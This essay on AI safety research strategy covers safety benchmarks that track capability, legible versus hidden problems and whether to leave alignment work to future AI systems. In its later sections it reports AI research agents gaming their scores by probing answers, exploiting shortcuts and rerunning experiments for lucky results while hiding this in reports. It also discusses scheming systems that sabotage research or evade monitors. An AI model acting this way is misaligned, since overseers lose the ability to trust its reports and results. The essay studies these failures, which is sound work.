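For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests were closely tied to general capability. The result could depend on the choice of measure, which few readers would notice. Two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations of 95.5% and 20.1% with accuracy.

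These figures show that ordinary progress in AI raises many safety scores, not that safety research makes AI more capable. If such a test measures something important, larger models will probably improve on it without help from safety researchers, who would do better to choose another problem. A rising score is false reassurance if the test measures something else. The negative correlations are more useful for choosing what to work on, because they point to problems that get worse as models improve.

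Ren and colleagues' data are too limited to support their further conclusion that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for research. They showed that people are bad at guessing which tests track capability, but they didn't cover research on models' internal workings, and none of their tests checked for a hidden aim in a model that behaves well.

Later studies have found the same problem in newer tests, with some complications. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran up to 22 models on four safety tests for AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending emails. In one test, R-Judge, models judge whether the record of an agent's actions is safe. Their headline scores had a 76% correlation with their scores on a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records they correctly identified had a correlation of only 16%.

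A model that answers "unsafe" for every record would also beat five of the 21 real models on the headline score. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so about 52.7% of its alarms would be correct, and it would catch every unsafe record. The score combines these two rates as 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69.

Wang and colleagues found the opposite relationship when they placed models in fictional scenarios that offered a chance to blackmail someone or leak information. Models with more general knowledge tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −44%. This fits what Ren and colleagues found for sycophancy. But all of these studies use few models, and results from small samples can be misleading. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between two safety tests when they compared seven models, but the correlation went from −64% to 2% when they used 18.

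The largest of these studies, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), compared 53 models on 56 tests. It found that tests labelled with the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently, which raises doubts about what the labels mean. One version of a well-known bias test, BBQ, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. It is often the only bias test that companies report for a new commercial model.

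According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies and governments base decisions about releasing models partly on these evaluations. A safety score that mostly measures capability could therefore lead a company to release a model sooner.

### How solving problems can bring deployment forward

Real improvements in safety can have the same effect. In a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger described a "ditch of danger". A badly aligned system doesn't do what customers want, so a company has no reason to deploy it. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful long before anyone has good reason to trust it, so the company then has a strong incentive to release it.

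Suppose a company gains 10 units each time its system works and loses 15 each time it visibly fails. If the system works half the time, the expected result per use is 5 − 7.5 = −2.5, so the company keeps it in the laboratory. Alignment research then raises the success rate to 80% and the expected result to 8 − 3 = 5, so the company releases it. The same research also cuts the chance that a released system would cause a catastrophe from 5% to 2%. The system is now safer, but its release has raised the risk to the world from almost nothing to 2%. Further research might cut that risk to 0.1%, but the company has no commercial reason to wait.

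Krueger imagined a company that could make a billion dollars from a system with a one in a million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 8,000 lives, but the company's calculation leaves out most of the harm because other people would suffer it. Krueger would personally want to refuse, but thought that if such systems existed, everyone would probably die very quickly.

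Wei Dai made a more general argument in November 2025, in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. A legible problem is one that company leaders and policymakers can understand, so they are unlikely to allow deployment while it remains unsolved. Dai's examples include a model that says it wants humans to go extinct, or one that helps terrorists build biological weapons. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may deploy a system without noticing that the problem remains. Dai concluded that solving legible problems brings deployment closer and leaves less time to solve illegible ones, so it has low or even negative expected value for preventing an existential catastrophe.

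Suppose researchers solve the legible problems in year *L*, leaders deploy a powerful system that same year, and researchers solve the hidden problems in year *I*. The world is then exposed to the hidden problems for *I* − *L* years, or not at all if *I* comes first. The last column below assumes a 5% chance of catastrophe in each year of exposure.

| | *L* | *I* | Years exposed | Chance of catastrophe |
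|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2032 | 2036 | 4 | 19% |
| Researchers solve legible problems two years sooner | 2030 | 2036 | 6 | 26% |
| The same work also speeds up work on hidden problems | 2030 | 2033 | 3 | 14% |
| Researchers had already solved the hidden problems | 2030 | 2029 | 0 | 0% |
| Leaders come to understand the hidden problems | 2036 | 2036 | 0 | 0% |

The second row is Dai's worry, and the third is Dai's reconstruction of how Christiano might answer it. On that view, researchers may have to align current models before they can learn to align systems whose work people can't evaluate, so work on a legible problem can be a step towards solving a less legible one. Dai would want to know how much the later work depends on the earlier work, and whether some even less legible problem would be safer and more valuable to work on.

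John Wentworth worried less that RLHF would give people false confidence than that work on legible problems often makes the hidden ones worse. A model trained to produce answers that people like may learn to produce answers that only look good, which makes its faults harder to see. In the table, that would move *I* later. Christiano addressed a similar concern in his 2023 defence of RLHF. He argued that researchers can still train models without it when they want to study the underlying faults, and that RLHF makes it easier to create realistic examples of a model misleading the people who judge it. He also doubted that leaving superficial faults in place would force anyone to find deeper solutions, since companies would cover up the faults with cruder methods.

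Wentworth was also suspicious of Dai's reasoning because an argument of the form "if we make this good change, people will respond badly, so we shouldn't make it" could count against almost any improvement. Dai replied that the usual argument against capabilities research has the same form, because a more capable AI does harm only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth thought capabilities research was different because it directly builds the dangerous thing.

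### Whether leaders wait

Dai's argument depends on leaders waiting to deploy AI until the legible problems are solved, and several commenters on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competitive pressure to make companies deploy a system even after researchers showed it had a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems.

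If leaders will deploy in 2030 no matter which problems remain unsolved, solving a legible problem can't bring deployment forward and only leaves the system with one fewer fault. A commenter applied this argument to Joe Carlsmith, whose move to Anthropic had prompted Dai's post. Carlsmith was going to work on the document that describes how Anthropic's models should behave. The commenter thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to slow down because of a poor document, so without Carlsmith the world would get equally dangerous AI on the same date, with worse instructions.

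Dai accepted that leaders might ignore some problems they understand, and restated the argument to cover only safety problems "that are actually likely to gate deployment". This version is easier to defend but applies to fewer projects. It also makes the disagreement partly a factual one about whether leaders would wait for a problem to be solved before deploying. Suppose alignment work solves a legible problem two years sooner. If leaders would have waited for the solution, deployment comes two years earlier, which adds two years of exposure to the hidden problems. If they wouldn't have waited, the work removes two years of exposure to the legible problem. When a year of exposure to either is equally dangerous, the work does net harm if the chance that leaders would wait is above 50%. When the hidden problems are three times as dangerous, that threshold falls to 25%.

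Visible problems can hold companies back, as the training slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic show, but companies have also released many models with known faults. One commenter who shared the worry about current releases noted that these systems aren't very dangerous, so how companies handle them may be a poor guide to what they would do with a system that could kill people.

Another objection to Dai was that the best time to work on a problem may be just after it becomes legible, because researchers can then produce it in experiments and check their solutions. The same project can therefore be more likely both to succeed and to speed up deployment. Dai's comparison assumed that the problems were equally difficult, but the problems researchers choose between usually differ in difficulty.

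### Making hidden problems visible

Dai's main advice was to make hidden problems legible. In the last row of the table, nobody solves the hidden problems any sooner, but leaders understand them and wait until 2036, so the exposure disappears. Dai therefore thought making a hidden problem highly legible was almost as good as solving it. Working directly on a solution seemed less promising to Dai, because a company is unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem it doesn't recognise.

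The advice fails if leaders won't wait even for problems they understand. It also requires someone to tell an important hidden problem from an unimportant one. Dai at first gave no examples, because people who couldn't see why a problem mattered would dismiss it as trivial. After many requests, Dai published a list of problems that Dai had tried to explain over the years, some of which had become better understood. One sceptic suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason, and that Dai's post could draw scarce researchers away from urgent work. Explaining a problem partly tests whether it is neglected for good reason. If informed people still see no danger after a clear explanation, the researchers who gave it should be somewhat less confident that there is one.

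A problem's legibility also depends on the audience. Some readers thought Shlegeris already followed Dai's logic when he looked for ways a company's default alignment plan would fail. The faults he looks for may be obvious to alignment researchers but not to the executives who will decide on deployment. On this reading, Dai and Shlegeris disagree mostly about which problems leaders will notice on their own in time. Dai is pessimistic about philosophical problems in particular, while people who work on today's models may expect further incidents to make most problems obvious.

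By Dai's standard, the experiments on emergent misalignment were valuable before anyone had a remedy, because they made a failure visible to companies and regulators. But Dai warned that working directly on a problem can go from helpful to harmful once leaders recognise it and make solving it a condition for deployment, and that organisations tend to continue such work out of habit. A commenter replied that problems usually become clear gradually, so trying to solve a half-understood one may be a good way to explain it.

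Dai applied the same reasoning to MIRI's public campaign, which focuses on takeover by misaligned AI. If that is the only danger the public understands, people would no longer see a reason to hold back after a breakthrough in alignment, even if other serious problems remained.

### Who will use the results

In 2024, the AI researcher Andrew Critch made the broader argument that no technical field, including alignment, is certain to help humanity. Many technical researchers, he wrote, look for such a field so that they don't have to worry about corporate ethics or geopolitics. The effect of a technical advance depends on who receives it and what they do with it, so researchers need some model of the people and institutions that will use their work.

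When researchers find a new way to make AI do what people want, companies use it almost immediately, in their products and in tools that help their staff build AI faster. An obedient coding assistant will help build an unsafe AGI if a user asks it to. Critch did not oppose alignment research, and didn't assume that faster AI progress is always worse, since a long delay could let computing power build up, as Forethought warned.

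Some of the disagreement with Critch was about what "alignment" means. If it means making a system pursue what its developers and users intend, an aligned system can do harm, because some people intend harm. One commenter would describe that outcome as successful alignment followed by a different failure. This distinction helps people see which problem a project is meant to solve, though it doesn't make the outcome less harmful. Krueger similarly distinguishes between a system aligned with its developer, which could concentrate power in very few hands, and one aligned with each of its users, which might produce something like anarchy.

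The same commenter's stronger reply was that work on obedience can still help in expectation. Suppose there is a 20% chance of catastrophe from AI that nobody can control and a 5% chance of catastrophe from people misusing AI that they can control. If a new method cuts the first chance to 10% and raises the second to 8%, the total falls from 25% to 18%, and the method is worth developing without a detailed study of its users. If it instead raises the chance of catastrophe from misuse to 17%, the total rises to 27%. Someone who thinks loss of control is by far the larger danger can reasonably support most alignment work on these grounds. Critch could still ask how they can estimate the increase in misuse without considering who the users will be.

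The effect of a result can depend heavily on who gets it. In another exchange, one commenter considered public demonstrations of danger overwhelmingly positive and cited BadLlama, a project on getting around the safeguards of Meta's Llama models. Someone else replied that the project did good because its results were public, and that a private company that kept the same work to itself might have used it only to remove the safeguards. But publishing a method of attack widely can be more dangerous than withholding it, so the researcher has to think about who would learn something new from it.

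Critch's argument can also make researchers too cautious. Every useful alignment method has some commercial use, and refusing to work on these methods will have protected nobody if powerful AI arrives without good ones. Another commenter expected optimistic people to do too much of this work and cautious people too little, because both are guessing at its effects.

### Questions to ask of a project

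A researcher can replace some of that guesswork without having a full strategy. These questions follow from the arguments above:

1. **Who would use the result first, and for what?** If the answer is a product team, how much sooner would the team get it than if it had to develop the method itself?
2. **Is anyone delaying a release because of this problem?** If so, which dangers would remain after it was solved, and do the people making the decision know about them?
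3. **Which harder problem does the work help with, and how?** "It will be useful for alignment later" is too vague to check.
4. **Would a larger model solve the problem anyway?** Results from several models of different sizes can give a rough answer.
5. **What evidence would make the researcher stop or change direction?**

Suppose a researcher finds a way to stop coding agents from changing files they weren't asked to change. Customers complain about this fault, so companies would probably fix it themselves within months. The research would make the product slightly easier to sell but do little for safety, unless people also learned something from it about harder cases.

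A better project might be to test whether agents trained with the new method stop making the changes or learn to hide them. Companies have little commercial reason to look for hidden changes. Evidence of hiding would give them reason to distrust the fix, but finding none would give them some reason to rely on it and might bring a release forward. The researcher should therefore decide before starting how strong a negative result must be to count as reassurance, and state that standard when publishing the result.

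## Whether to leave the research to future AI systems

Even a project that does well on these questions may not be worth a person's time if an AI system could do it in an afternoon a few years from now. Anthropic thinks automated alignment research, in which AI systems do all or most of the work, is increasingly important if safety research is to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. If automation succeeds soon, human work done today might contribute little. Work done then would also suffer less from the nearsightedness that worried Ord, because the dangerous systems would be closer.

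*We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* gives a reason for waiting that would apply even if AI systems could not automate the research. Its author expects outcomes to depend "significantly if not primarily" on the "last mile" work that the first AGI developer and its close partners do in the roughly two years before AGI. An alignment method has to suit the system's design and size and the company's willingness to pay for safety, none of which is known far in advance. Some problems may appear only during training, such as an AI that tries to hide its thoughts from interpretability tools. The author thinks the last two years matter even more if the solution relies on AI systems to do research, because systems that do it well will exist only near the end.

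A commenter objected that this assumes a single AGI that arrives suddenly, when several companies might improve their systems gradually. The author first expected the transition to take a year or two, then withdrew that estimate and gave a median of about 3.5 years, with a 90% range from six months to 15 years. If the change is that gradual, there may be no distinct last two years before AGI. People may also not recognise those years at the time, even though they are starting now if AGI arrives at the end of 2028.

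### How much early work would count

Suppose 1,000 people do alignment research for three years, which gives 3,000 researcher-years. AI then multiplies their output for half a year before the world needs an answer. At normal speed those six months would add 500 researcher-years, so a tenfold speed-up adds 5,000 and a hundredfold speed-up adds 50,000. The last column of the table uses Cotton-Barratt's assumption that each tenfold increase in total work raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points.

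| AI multiplies output by | Researcher-years added in the half-year | Earlier human work as a share of the total | What the earlier work adds to the chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 75% | 12 points |
| 10 | 5,000 | 37.5% | 4 points |
| 100 | 50,000 | about 6% | half a point |

If AI speeds up research a hundredfold for half a year, three years of earlier work by the whole field makes very little difference. But the speed-up might be shorter. If it lasts only two weeks, it adds about 3,800 researcher-years, and the earlier work is 44% of the total.

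The speed-up might also never come. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI multiplies output a hundredfold and a 10% chance that automation fails, because the systems aren't good enough or nobody can trust them. If it fails, the total is only 3,500 researcher-years, and by Cotton-Barratt's formula an extra year is worth about 15 times as much as it would be if automation succeeded. So more than 60% of the expected value of an extra researcher-year today comes from the 10% chance that automation fails. Even people who are nearly sure that AI will take over the research have good reason to choose work that would help if it doesn't.

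### Steps, experiments and checking

Counting researcher-years is misleading when research steps must be done in sequence. If each step takes people three months of thinking and programming and then three months of training runs, they complete six steps in three years. Suppose AI then does the thinking and programming a hundred times faster for a final half-year, but the training runs take as long as before. Each step still takes slightly more than three months, so AI completes almost two more. People have completed about three quarters of the steps, although they supplied only 6% of the labour.

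AI does a larger share of the research when experiments are shorter. If each run takes a week, people complete about 11 steps in three years and AI completes about 23 in half a year, so the human share falls to a third. Many alignment experiments are at least this quick. Carlsmith notes that they often need less computing power than capabilities experiments, and that researchers don't have to wait for slow physical processes as biologists do. But some serious failures may appear only after a system has worked by itself for days, and researchers may need many such runs to study them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that alignment may improve more slowly than capability for this reason.

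Somebody also has to check the results. In the final half-year, 1,000 people can spend at most 500 researcher-years on review. If checking a result takes a tenth as much work as producing it by hand, they can check what would have taken 5,000 researcher-years to produce by hand. A hundredfold speed-up is then worth no more than a tenfold one unless AI systems do some of the checking, and people would then need a reason to trust those checks.

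### Judging a result or trusting its source

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith wants people to try extremely hard to automate the research. The first goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term from the AI researcher Jan Leike. Carlsmith uses it for an AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence could also build an alignment MVP, and the MVP might be much easier to build. Carlsmith therefore thinks it was a mistake to judge the difficulty of alignment by how hard it would be for people to solve the whole problem unaided.

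Even an AI system capable of good research might not provide it, because people may be unable to tell good work from bad. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of judging work. People can examine the output, as a physicist does when checking the claims in a string theory textbook, or they can examine the process that produced it, for instance by looking at professors' reputations and the quality of peer review.

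Most real judgments of a piece of work depend partly on the work itself and partly on what is known about whoever produced it. A detective may believe an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect seems unable to invent such a good story. The same alibi from a superintelligence would prove very little. A manager's code review may catch honest mistakes but miss a bug that an employee has hidden on purpose. The review is still good enough if the manager has other grounds for trusting the employee. Alignment researchers usually have such grounds for trusting their colleagues, but they have much less evidence that AI systems can be trusted.

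To help them examine AI output, people can divide a hard question into smaller ones, or have AI systems argue opposite sides while a person judges. Nobody knows how far these methods will work. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of people with no training in physics could judge new string theory, even if they divided up the work and listened to a debate.

Researchers can examine the process by testing how a system's behaviour carries over from work they can check to work they can't. They might train it on easy physics problems, see whether it does honest work on harder ones they can still mark, and use the result to predict how it will behave on problems they can't mark. They can also look inside the system for signs of deception. These methods may fail if the system is scheming, meaning it is deliberately misleading people to gain power. Such a system could sabotage its research or withhold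 its best ideas, so people would need much stronger checks on the output. In 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, and plausible that the first AI systems capable of doing this research wouldn't be either if they arrived soon.

Research is easiest to judge when it has a numerical score. Ordinary experimental science may have no single score, but people can test an interpretation against new data, and they have a good record of eventually agreeing. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or an overall strategy for AI safety, has no such test at the time people need to judge it, so they can only think and argue, and they often keep disagreeing. Alignment researchers already disagree about which existing work is good, so an AI "as good as a top expert" could mean quite different things depending on who chose the expert.

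Carlsmith therefore wants to automate experimental alignment research first and use it to improve the methods for judging everything else. For instance, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI assistance let those people spot the mistakes. This order is sensible, but it requires people to recognise good experimental work from the start. Automation also needs time, computing power, staff, and examples of excellent research to train on, and such a young field has few of those examples. Carlsmith worries that talk of passing the problem to AI will make people complacent, and thinks human labour matters a great deal before automation.

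### Automated researchers with a score to improve

AI systems can already do some alignment research when success can be measured with a number. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (spring 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem about supervising a model more capable than its supervisor. A small model labels examples, often wrongly, and the researcher has to train a larger model well despite the errors. A score of 0 means the larger model does no better than the small model, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

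Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, using about 800 hours of combined work and roughly $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, though another promising one failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on a commercial Claude model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspected they hadn't adapted it well.

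The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. They could submit answers as often as they liked, so they changed one answer at a time and watched the score to find the correct one. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, which let them avoid the supervision problem completely. The researchers kept adding protections, and the agents kept finding new ways to cheat. Wen and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty in alignment research is shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing measures on which agents can improve their scores without exploiting flaws in the measures.

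Chen and colleagues ran a broader trial, published in August 2026. Teams of five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and saw its scores, then kept trying for up to 48 hours. For each fault, the researchers hid one benchmark from the agents. On all ten hidden benchmarks, training with the leading method improved on the original model's score.

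Twenty-eight people with experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each on proposals for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was not direct. They also gave some agents a human idea to start from, which made no clear difference.

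The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the training hardware, compared with $150 an hour for the people. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same model in hope of a lucky score, and none of the cheats became a reported method. The reported methods may have had side effects. All ten lowered the model's score on following instructions, and the test for lost ability could miss a drop of about ten points.

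One small study in the trial was closer to what companies would need. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received only some of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. The result suggests that a trusted system could do much of the routine work on its successor. It doesn't show that the successor is safe in ways the audit doesn't measure. Chen and colleagues also point out that agents have no score to improve when a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

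### Open-ended research

AI systems have done much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One question, which came partly from researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when data no longer resembles what a model was trained on. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate funds for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

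The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections. The agents had done the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no human help, although most colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck. They failed mainly through poor judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours on the evidence of small, weak experiments, then finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

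The agents' own AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the experts later criticised. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research, and gave too much weight to one lenient review tool that recommended acceptance. Both papers were bad, so the trial couldn't show whether the harsher reviewers would have recognised a good one. It therefore doesn't establish that AI is already better at judging research than at doing it.

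The experts knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Two papers are also a very small sample, though GPT-5.6 Sol made much the same mistakes when given one of the same tasks.

The research group Epoch AI found similar weaknesses when it asked models to invent a training method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave 3,000 GPU hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The models were asked to match a recent human-designed method, which neither had seen, for training a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjustment for slower training, and Fable's brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and mostly hid this in their reports.

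Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training did better but still didn't match it, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. Epoch AI has also tested more recent models on its own everyday work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard it expects of its employees. But Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast, and that these models score far better than those of a year ago. Today's failures are therefore a poor reason to expect the same ones in two years.

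### A speed-up that may not reach alignment

The best outside evidence of how much AI already accelerates research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

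The estimate is uncertain. It rests largely on a benchmark index that gave 1.9 times the earlier rate for Anthropic's models, but only 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

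Doubling the rate of model improvement can reduce the amount of alignment research done before a dangerous system arrives. If the system would have arrived in three years, it arrives in eighteen months instead, and 1,000 people will have done 1,500 researcher-years of alignment work rather than 3,000. They would match the original total only if AI also doubled their output. The trials give some reason to expect this for problems where progress can be scored, and much less reason for other problems.

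Anyone who plans to wait until AI systems are good enough at research also has to be able to tell when they are. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Which work can wait

People can probably leave much of the work that can be scored reliably to future AI systems. This includes tuning training methods against existing benchmarks, repeating a known experiment on more models, and trying many variations of a technique. Someone who spends 2027 adjusting a fix for sycophancy in a small model by hand will probably see an AI agent do better in a weekend. Some of this work is still worth doing now, such as fixing a fault that is already harming users. Routine work also helps junior researchers learn to recognise good work, and the field will need people with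 that skill.

Tests of research quality have to be developed before AI systems take over the research, because automated research is of little use without them. Suppose 5% of the papers that AI systems write are sound, and reviewers accept 80% of the sound papers and 10% of the unsound ones. Only about 30% of the accepted papers would then be sound, however many papers the systems write. If better tests helped reviewers accept only 1% of the unsound papers, 81% of the accepted papers would be sound.

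Such tests take time to prepare. Experts have to supply research questions whose answers no model has seen, grade the results carefully, and include good papers as well as bad ones. They also have to keep finding new questions, since later models may learn the answers from published papers, as happened with Epoch AI's test.

Before relying on results from the first AI researchers, people also need evidence that these systems can be trusted. They can't get all of that evidence from the systems themselves, because a system that would sabotage alignment research could also sabotage a study of whether it does. One useful experiment would be to instruct a model to hide a flaw in an alignment project and see whether reviewers find it. Chen and colleagues' monitor caught their agents cheating, but those agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and the monitor might miss agents that were.

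A third task for people now is to find ways to measure faults that have no benchmark. AI systems that do research are best at fixing what people can already measure, so they could make Wei Dai's worry about legible problems more serious. A person who turns a hidden problem into a good test lets these systems work on that problem too.

It is less clear whether conceptual research can be left to future AI systems. Carlsmith expects safe superintelligence to require a lot of it, but is cautiously optimistic that people can build the first trustworthy AI researchers without major conceptual advances. Someone who agrees could leave a general theory of agency until AI can help, and concentrate on the concepts needed to judge whether those first systems are safe. But if Kosoy is right that tests need a theory behind them, people have to develop the theory before they hand research over to AI. In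 that case, they should be working on it now, because its steps take years and must be done in order.
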